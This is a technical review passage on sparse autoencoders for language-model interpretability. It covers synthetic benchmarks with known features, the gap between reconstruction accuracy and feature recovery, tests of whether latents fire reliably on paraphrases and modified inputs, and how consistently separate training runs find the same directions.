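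In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask whether two SAEs trained on the same data will agree on both their directions and their active latents, a question that does not depend on true features. They prove that SAEs with the same directions can still differ in their active latents, because for some dictionaries every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. The two SAEs must nearly agree on both directions and active latents if reconstruction error is low, the data are varied enough and the directions that occur together are sufficiently distinct. This last condition is easier to check than the one in Peng and colleagues' postulate because it concerns only the combinations of latents that the SAE uses.

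Nelson and colleagues' synthetic experiments show that the encoder can be the weak point. They generated data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with both positive and negative strengths. An ordinary TopK SAE did badly, as expected, since it cannot produce negative strengths. A version that could produce them learned similar dictionaries from one run to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, but only 49% of the latents active in either of two runs were active in both. When a slower algorithm chose the latents from the same dictionaries, this overlap rose to 91%. With an encoder that revises its output in five steps, it reached 99.7%.

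A standard encoder computes each latent's reading from a single dot product. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved that when feature directions overlap, no fixed dot product followed by a function of that one number can give the correct probability that a feature is present, under their model of noisy activations. That probability also depends on the evidence for the other features. In their example, wet grass could be due to rain or to a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the roof provides no direct evidence about the sprinkler. The result covers L1, JumpReLU and, once they use a fixed threshold, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but not TopK, where whether a latent is active depends on the readings of all the others.

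### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody can compare a dictionary with the true features of a real model, so the clearest tests use artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They built each activation vector as a sum of about 20 of these directions, with random positive strengths, so the data followed the linear representation hypothesis by design. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the data, each with a target L0 of 20 and 3,200 latents, enough for every feature.

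They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of squared error to the total variance of the activations. They measured recovery of each true feature by its highest cosine similarity with any latent's decoder direction.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The result of Vafaii and colleagues suggests that competition between TopK latents on each input may be another reason.

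In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs to one input in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare features that researchers find in real SAEs. All four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but they learned very different dictionaries. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

This is less surprising given how little the rare features contribute. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that missed the other 57% of features would lose only about 1% of the explained variance.

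Rare features are also harder to learn. Vafaii and colleagues point out that a feature active on a share p of inputs contributes to the average training update only in proportion to p. Under plain gradient descent, an SAE would therefore learn the rarest features in this experiment about 20,000 times more slowly than the most common ones. Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the updates. In a simplified analysis that treats the true strengths as known, this rescaling reduces the ratio at best to its square root, around 140.

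These results seem to conflict with the simulations of Peng and colleagues, in which SAEs recovered features well. The difference is partly because Peng and colleagues used only TopK SAEs, and partly because of interference. When k features with random directions are active in d dimensions, they add noise to the reading of any other feature. This noise is about √(k/d) times the reading of a feature that is present, which is 0.13 for 8 features in 512 dimensions and 0.45 for 20 features in 100 dimensions. At 0.45, around 40 of the absent features get a higher reading by chance than a typical active feature should have. Real models probably lie in between. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with an L0 of 80 to 320 on a model with 2,304 dimensions. If L0 matched the true number of active features, the noise would be between 0.19 and 0.37.

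The results don't contradict the recovery principle either. When an SAE has as many latents as there are features, the tail T(m) is zero, so the principle guarantees that the SAE recovers every feature if its loss is close enough to the best possible. But the three unsuccessful kinds of SAE left about a third of the variance unexplained, while the true directions with an ideal encoder could explain nearly all of it. The principle applies only to near-optimal dictionaries and doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

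### SynthSAEBench

Random, independent features imitate language poorly, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger and more realistic benchmark, SynthSAEBench, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

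On average, 34 features are active on each input. Their frequencies follow a power law with exponent 0.5, with the most common feature active on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%. This tail is too heavy for the recovery principle's power-law guarantee to apply. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which each parent has four children. A child is active only when its parent is, siblings are never active together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The benchmark also adds weaker correlations between features.

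The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because SAEs trained on real models probably have fewer latents than the model has features. To measure how closely the latents' directions matched the features' directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired latents with features one to one and averaged the cosine similarities. To measure whether latents fired on the right inputs, they used the F1 score, which is high only if a latent fires on most inputs that contain its feature and on few that don't.

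Matryoshka SAEs came closest to the true features on both measures, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 score peaked at around 0.88, while logistic regression classifiers trained with the correct answers for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. A linear readout could therefore extract the information from the activations. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly to each other. No kind of SAE recovered the features perfectly, even though every feature was a fixed direction.

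Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best. They repeatedly pick the latent whose direction best matches what is left of the activation vector and subtract its contribution. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, every other kind of SAE explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, but their directions and F1 scores got worse. The researchers concluded that these SAEs were exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

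A rough calculation shows how this can happen. In the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about a third with any given vector. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about a ninth of its squared length. Twenty such steps remove most of the squared length, even if none of the directions is related to the true features. In 1,536 dimensions, the best match among random directions is much weaker, so this shortcut no longer works.

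However, a method that uses this shortcut does not necessarily find worse directions than its rivals. Vafaii and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that going from 768 to 256 dimensions lowered the average cosine similarity only from 0.71 to 0.68 for matching pursuit, but from 0.73 to 0.49 for BatchTopK. They also gave each SAE 16,384 latents, one for every feature, and tested how much the standard kinds could be improved by training changes such as restarting latents that had stopped firing and adjusting the target sparsity.

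| Kind of SAE | Average cosine similarity with true directions | F1 for the rarest quarter of features | Latents that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54, improved to 0.81 | 0.30, improved to 0.59 | 1,672, reduced to 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48, improved to 0.86 | 0.19, improved to 0.73 | 8,092, reduced to 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58, improved to 0.84 | 0.41, improved to 0.85 | 5,159, reduced to 495 |
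| L1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | fewer than 1 |

BeFOND is Vafaii and colleagues' own method. It replaces the encoder with repeated rounds in which overlapping latents suppress each other, and its learning rule partly compensates for how rarely some features occur. It was the most successful method, but the standard SAEs also improved. Almost half of the original JumpReLU SAE's latents never fired, so most of the rare features could not get their own latents. Better training raised that SAE's average cosine similarity from 0.48 to 0.86 without changing the data or the size of the dictionary. An SAE's failure to find a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

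Each of the improved figures comes from a single training run. A more basic limitation of all these experiments is that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of correlation or hierarchy for a real model, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. SynthSAEBench also leaves out features with more than one dimension. Real models are probably messier than the benchmark, so it is better for identifying methods that don't work than for proving that a method will work on a language model.

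### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Developers of SAEs have usually judged them by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents, reasoning that with so few latents, wrong directions should cause large errors. The synthetic experiments show three ways an SAE can reconstruct activations well with wrong or missing directions. It can miss most features if they are rare, because rare features contribute little to the variance. It can fit activations with directions that happen to be close, especially when the dictionary is large compared with the number of dimensions. It can also merge features that tend to occur together. In SynthSAEBench, stronger correlations between features raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1 scores.

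Better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean better latents. Korznikov and colleagues found a fivefold difference in recovery between SAEs with the same explained variance, and in SynthSAEBench the Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values reconstructed almost as well as fully trained ones.

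The theorems connect reconstruction with the true directions only when the error is close to the smallest possible and the features meet the other conditions. Researchers can estimate that smallest error in artificial data, where they know the true features, but not in a language model, so they can't tell whether an SAE that explains 71% of the variance there is near the optimum. A large error shows that the dictionary and encoder together miss part of the activations. The missing part could be rare features, common features that the encoder failed to detect, or something that isn't a sparse sum of fixed directions.

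## Whether a feature fires on every input that carries its concept

With artificial data, researchers can score each latent against the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured precision (how often the concept is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the concept is present). These correspond to specificity and sensitivity, respectively.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity is much use alone. A latent that fires on every token has perfect sensitivity for every concept, and one that fires on a single mention of rain and nothing else has perfect specificity for rain. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes the same distinction by saying that a group of units "detects" a concept if it covers every instance, and "separates" it only if it also excludes everything else.

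### Why a list of top examples is not enough

In a language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers usually label a latent by reading the ten or twenty texts on which it is most active. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a latent fires on 200 of them and on nothing else. Its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is only 20%. Every text on the list contains a harmful request, and the list could look exactly the same if the latent fired on all 1,000.

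The two quantities are related:

sensitivity = specificity × (share of inputs on which the latent fires) / (share of inputs that contain the concept)

A researcher can count how often the latent fires and estimate its specificity by reading examples, so only the denominator is hard to estimate.

Top examples can also make a feature seem more specific than it is. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They recorded one final-layer vector for each of 624,712 sentences from four collections and read the ten sentences with the highest value for a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and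 a coat.

Neuron 221 was typical, as the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. They agreed that the top sentences shared a pattern for 82% of randomly chosen directions and 80% of neurons, but found one in only 14% of random sets of sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences come from a different cluster in each collection.

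Some patterns did carry over. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. About 1.6% showed the same trend in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. The illusion should be weaker for SAE latents, because they are inactive on most text and a researcher can sample everything on which they fire. But a label based on one collection of text is still a guess about the others.

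### Case studies of single latents

Bricken and colleagues avoided the denominator problem by choosing concepts that a simple program can recognise. One of their latents fires on Arabic script, which has its own range of character codes, so they could estimate how much more likely each token was in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. This share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its strength is above 5, so a list of only the strongest examples would have made the latent look more specific to Arabic than it is. The latent also affects the model's output as its label suggests, since the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens in a passage when Bricken and colleagues set the latent's strength to zero.

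The latent's sensitivity was lower. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different latent for Arabic script fired on exactly those five. When the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the main latent fires only on the second, and another latent fires on the first.

Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activity correlated at 0.74 with the program's score for Arabic script. For two rare yes-or-no variables, the correlation is roughly √(specificity × sensitivity), so a specificity of 81% and a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because Bricken and colleagues also took into account how strongly the latent fired.

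Some of the apparent errors of a latent that fires on DNA sequences arose because the program failed to recognise sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters. No other latent in that dictionary specialises in DNA, so a concept is not always split among several latents, as Arabic is. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged choosing their examples because they were easy to analyse.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs with up to 34 million latents to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked closely at latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Because no simple program can recognise neuroscience, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each latent matched its label. The strong activations all matched well, but weaker ones were less specific.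 For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired faintly on other San Francisco landmarks.

The Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. They tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and in each one this latent had a higher average activation than any other.

Templeton and colleagues tested another latent by varying the input. It fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It also fired on code that divides by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code, and suspected that many other latents represent errors too.

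These checks used chosen examples, and Templeton and colleagues said they found sensitivity difficult to quantify. An unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to produce, and a latent may represent something narrower than its label.

Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson at Anthropic tried to measure how often each latent fires when its concept is present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the relevance of each of the four concepts to 160,000 short passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three latents were inactive on most of the passages where their concept was present, including some that Claude rated 9 or 10. The brain sciences latent was inactive on a passage about proteins that inhibit nerve growth, and the tourist attractions latent was inactive on one about Angkor Wat.

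The labels may be part of the problem. Most of the top examples printed for the brain sciences latent come from people discussing books and courses about the mind, so "brain sciences" may be too broad a description. As with Arabic, other latents covered some of the gaps. One fired close to the word "brain" in texts where the original latent often didn't fire. But Turner and colleagues could not account for all the clear instances of a concept even by combining interpretable latents.

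### New text without a label

When a test starts from a label, a low score can mean that the latent is unreliable or that the label is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test that needs no label:

1. Collect 15 snippets on which the latent fires. Ten contain its strongest activations, and the other five come from a random sample that favours strong ones. Each snippet consists of the activating token and up to ten tokens on either side.
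2. Show the snippets to another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked. Ask it to write new texts that keep what the snippets have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Measure the share of ten new texts on which the latent fires.

In early trials, they added a written description of the latent to the prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate it. They believed automated descriptions were sometimes too general.

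Tian and colleagues excluded latents for which they could not find 15 snippets in 2 million tokens. They also excluded any latent that fired on fewer than 90% of its snippets without the surrounding text. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, these requirements removed 51% of the latents examined in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 79% in those with about a million.

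The 90% rule is sensible, since a latent that doesn't fire on its own shortened examples can't be expected to fire on imitations of them. But the rule favours simple latents that need little context, and across 112 smaller SAEs it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded latents may work well on full documents, and others may be unreliable.

Tian and colleagues ran a blind comparison with human annotators to check that the new texts resembled the snippets. It covered only latents with an auto-interpretation score of at least 0.9, which means that a language model can use a written explanation of the latent to predict very accurately where it fires. Annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as "indistinguishable" from its snippets, compared with 83% of real snippets. With 62 generated texts and 24 real ones, the difference could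 easily be chance. Annotators judged only one generated text to be unrelated, so the failures can't be mainly due to bad imitations.

The most detailed results are for a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 met the requirements, and most of these had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with auto-interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight never fired on the new texts, though for three of these the reason may be that the relevant words came right at the start, with no context before them.

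Most of the interpretable latents that Tian and colleagues could test were reliable, but a good interpretability score doesn't guarantee reliability, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often a latent fires or how close its direction is to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. It may be more closely related to stability across training runs. In a model that predicts protein structures, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, among latents specific to one type of amino acid, those that fired on a larger share of its occurrences were more likely to reappear in other runs.

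Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, between 0.92 and 0.94 for the Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline persisted after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fire, and it appeared in all seven kinds of SAE they tested. One known cause of missed firings is feature absorption, in which specific latents fire in place of a general one. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main latent for words that start with S misses three words out of ten, and other latents fire on those instead.

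These scores are much higher than the results of Turner and colleagues would suggest, because the new texts imitate a latent's own examples. If the brain sciences latent really responds to people recommending books about the mind, GPT-4.1-mini will write more of those recommendations and the latent may score close to 1. A high score therefore means that a latent fires consistently on text like its own examples, not that it will fire on every text that matches its label.

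### Paraphrases and the cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. They measured a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on the paraphrase, given that it is active on the original.

They trained TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and called latents "common" if they fire at least half the time and "rare" if they fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time. The Arabic-script concept, at 0.13% of tokens, would be too rare to test by this standard. In the largest SAE, about three-quarters of the latents that ever fired did so less than 0.5% of the time, and only 24 were common.

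When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 latents with k = 128, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585. Common latents stayed above 0.95. To find out whether the number of latents or k was responsible, they trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of k. Averaged over k, the sensitivity of rare latents was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 for the three sizes, with no clear trend. The effect of k was much larger:

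| k | Sensitivity of rare latents, averaged over the three sizes | Texts with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Reconstruction became more accurate over the same range, so a developer who chose k by reconstruction error alone would have picked the SAE with the least reliable rare latents.

The last column of the table suggests the reason. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5, 4, 1.02 and 1.00. If a paraphrase raises the lowest score to 1.03, the latent with 1.02 drops out, although its own score has not changed. With a larger k, the cutoff tends to fall among many weak latents with nearly equal scores, where tiny changes alter the ranking.

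Huang and colleagues tested this by sorting the latents selected on each original text by their distance from the cutoff. Of the eighth nearest the cutoff, 94% dropped out after the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of the eighth furthest from it. Weak activations were also fragile in one of Google's JumpReLU SAEs, which use a threshold for each latent instead of a ranking. In that SAE, 62% of the activations closest to the threshold disappeared, compared with 1.5% of those furthest above it.

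These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell in larger dictionaries and rose slightly with L0. The choice of examples probably explains much of the difference. Tian and colleagues relied mostly on strong activations, while Huang and colleagues counted every activation, and a larger k adds mainly weak ones. The largest dictionary in the GPT-2 experiment also had less than a fifth as many latents as the smallest from Gemma Scope. When Huang and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, with k fixed at 64, the sensitivity of rare latents did fall, from 0.672 to 0.647.

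They then tried to repair the problem with an extra term in the training loss. For a latent i that is active on the original text, the term is

λ × max(0, γ − (aᵢ − B))

aᵢ is the latent's score on the paraphrase, and B is a weighted average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The penalty is zero when aᵢ exceeds B by at least γ. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, and hardly changed the reconstruction error. A simpler penalty that widened the gap at the cutoff on every text quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less sensitive.

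The repair made little difference in two other models, with a gain of 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B. It also made latents fire more on unrelated text. In a separate check, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 69% to 76%, but the share active on a paraphrase of a different text also rose, from 45% to 51%. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore seems to come from latents firing more readily on any text.

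That 45% is a problem for the whole experiment. If a supposedly rare latent is active on almost half of unrelated texts, its activity is weak evidence about what a text means. Huang and colleagues trained the SAE to reconstruct single tokens but applied it to the average of up to 64 tokens' activation vectors. The scores also depend on the choice of texts. The same unrepaired SAEs scored 0.585 on the first set of paraphrases and 0.467 on the second, a bigger difference than the one between the small and large SAEs. The finding that latents near a cutoff drop out easily is more secure than any individual sensitivity score.

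### Should a latent survive a paraphrase?

Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o to use different words and sentence structure, and in one pair "transcends language" became "surpasses language barriers". A latent that tracks the word "transcends" should stop firing when the word disappears, but here it would count as unreliable for doing so.

Huang and colleagues accept that some latents may be of this kind, and such latents can be useful. In a well-known experiment, researchers removed gender-related latents from a classifier that had learned from biased data. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that latents for specific tokens would have been enough for this to work.

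This objection considerably weakens the paraphrase results, because Huang and colleagues did not measure how many of the lost latents tracked wording that the paraphrase had removed. The removed wording could even partly explain the effect of k, if a larger k lets in more latents for individual words.

This objection has less force against Tian and colleagues. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the latent's own examples and told it to preserve any trait they all shared. If every example contained the same word, the new texts should have contained it too. Human annotators could still have overlooked a subtler trigger, such as a word's position in the text, but they would have been less likely to miss a change of vocabulary.

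### Adding an adjective

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, kept the word and changed what came before it. They compared the set of latents active on the noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel" with the set active on the same noun in "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If latents stand for separate concepts, the adjective should add some latents to the set and remove none. The researchers measured

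loss = (latents active on the noun without the adjective but not with it) / (all latents active on the noun without it)

They did this for 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The loss was typically between 20% and 60%. It grew as they added adjectives and was often larger in deeper layers.

SAEs can pass this kind of test on suitable data. When Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations from known directions, wide enough SAEs activated nearly the same latents for two features together as for each separately. A TopK SAE can't pass in general, because it has to drop one latent whenever it adds another, but other kinds of SAE lost latents to a similar extent.

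Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce feature absorption, lost latents at broadly similar rates, so absorption does not fully explain the losses. Bolik and colleagues also considered interference from the adjective and judged it unlikely to account for losses this large.

The researchers looked for traces of the missing latents by applying the same SAE to earlier layers. In the middle of the model, about 60% of the missing latents had been active at some earlier layer. Around 80% of these now had readings close to zero on the noun itself, and few had strongly negative ones. This suggests that their signal had faded without anything in the model actively opposing it. Recording only whether a latent is on or off misses such gradual changes, so researchers who rely on a latent would do better to look at its strength.

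Losing a latent is sometimes correct. In the shorter sentence, "shovel" comes straight after "a", so a latent for nouns in that position should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The experiment counted all the latents on the noun and did not establish how often a latent that represents shovels was lost. The lost latents had slightly lower auto-interpretation scores than those that remained, which suggests that the clearest latents may be somewhat more robust. Bolik and colleagues also warn that results for adjectives may not apply to paraphrases.

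Sets of active latents were also a poor guide to which things people consider similar. Bolik and colleagues grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by how many active latents they shared, and compared the groups with human categories such as birds. The best match was worse than the best match from the model's own vectors without an SAE. The overlap between a category's latents and a member's latents had almost no relation to how typical of the category people considered that member.

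## Whether separate training runs find the same directions

The sensitivity tests were run on dictionaries that had already been trained. But an SAE starts training from random weights, and even a latent that fires reliably may owe its direction partly to those weights. To check this, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations from one language model and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. A direction that most of these SAEs learn is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

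### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so researchers match latents between two SAEs by comparing their directions. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the latent in the second that has the highest cosine similarity to it, and lets several latents share a partner. One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximise total similarity. The choice of method makes little difference in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that most latents get the same similarity under both methods. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a 98% overlap between the sets of latents that the two methods matched.

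Random directions almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match. In d dimensions, their similarities average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 this is 0.036, so 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations above the mean. Even the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.14.

This calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly, but a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In an extreme case, if 16,384 random directions lay within the same 20 dimensions, each would have about three matches above 0.7 by chance. An untrained model is a fairer baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A large share of latents recurred in nearly every run for the trained model, but very few did for the random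 copy.

A similarity of 0.7 is still a loose match, since it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Even a perfect match in direction doesn't guarantee that two latents fire on the same text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure similarity in firing as

average of f × g / √(average of f² × average of g²)

where f and g are the two latents' strengths on the same tokens. They prove that this number can be 0 when the cosine similarity is 1, and 1 when the cosine similarity is 0, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

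For example, suppose two dictionaries each have two latents with the model's rain direction, one that fires on summer rain and one that fires on winter rain. The first dictionary's summer latent and the second dictionary's winter latent have the same direction but never fire together. Now suppose a model always adds two perpendicular directions together at equal strength, and both dictionaries have a latent for each. The first dictionary's latent for one direction always fires with the second dictionary's latent for the other, although their cosine similarity is 0.

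Suvorikova and colleagues also allow partial matches between latents. They weight each latent by its average squared activation and let this weight be split among several latents in the other dictionary. In SAEs trained on a tiny language model of children's stories, almost 99% of the weight of a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a single counterpart, but this made up only 55% of the counterpart's weight.

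Agreement measured this way can also depend on the text. The same five SAEs disagreed 2.6% more on stories about family than on stories about animals. The effect may be limited to the tiny model, because the confidence intervals for the difference included zero in three larger models. Comparing decoder directions doesn't require text, which is one reason most studies do it.

### How many latents recur

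Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. This figure fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. The shared fraction was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

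On Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries and larger values of k lowered the fraction of latents shared between training runs, and longer training raised it. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs did.

Paulo and Belrose also found that latents recurring in more runs had better auto-interpretation scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated explanation. So a single run can miss latents that people would find interpretable. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

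Paulo and Belrose also warned about Gemma Scope, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team had told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. An earlier study had matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, and they think this result probably depends on the shared seed. The shared seed is also a problem for anyone who uses the collection to test whether directions recur.

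In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that this pessimism is premature. They want researchers to report consistency between runs routinely, because otherwise every new SAE needs to be interpreted from scratch and nobody can check a published finding on another run. They also point out that work on steering, removing biases or erasing knowledge already assumes that the latents involved are stable. Their measure of consistency is the average similarity of one-to-one pairs:

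consistency = (|cos(d₁, d₁′)| + |cos(d₂, d₂′)| + … + |cos(dₙ, dₙ′)|) / n

Here dᵢ and dᵢ′ are the directions of the i-th pair.

For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.80. This is not directly comparable with 42%, because a pair with a similarity of 0.65 contributes to the average but doesn't count as shared. But 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so these SAEs probably agreed more than those of Paulo and Belrose, which had twice as many latents and came from a different part of the model. Song and colleagues had also chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is achievable but not typical.

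SAEs can be far less consistent in other settings, including within the same family of models. In Jedryszek and Crook (2026), *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the even smaller Pythia-70M shared less than 2% of their latents by the strict standard of Paulo and Belrose, and fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7.

Song and colleagues found a TopK SAE more consistent across training runs than an SAE with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. A likely reason is that Song and colleagues averaged over every latent, including the many in their L1 SAE that almost never fired. These latents were unlikely to match between runs, and they lowered the average.

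The case for TopK also rests on a uniqueness theorem, which is similar to that of Peng and colleagues and has the same weakness of requiring perfect reconstruction. In synthetic data with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because each run used its surplus latents differently. Two runs can therefore disagree without either having missed the true features.

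### Which latents recur

Gerasimov and colleagues asked which latents recur by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They took one SAE as a reference and estimated each latent's reappearance probability:

p = (number of other SAEs with a direction at a similarity of at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75, and few latents were in the middle of the range. Roughly half were stable (p ≥ 0.95), and 8 to 10% were unstable (p ≤ 0.05).

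Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling and punctuation. Typical explanations are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and words ending in "-el". Stable latents respond, for example, to the phrase "no longer", reflexive pronouns or words related to peace. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given 50 labelled explanations of each kind, but not told what the labels meant, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new ones.

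A perfect explanation score was 4.5 times as common among stable latents. But SAEs trained on the random copy of GPT-2 could also get high scores, although their latents hardly recurred, so automated explanations would not have revealed that the random copy had no features to find.

The stable latents also contribute more to reconstructing the model's activations and preserving its predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents from the SAE's output and used the result in place of the model's own activation. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%. Removing the unstable latents still increased the reconstruction error and the model's prediction loss much less than removing the stable ones.

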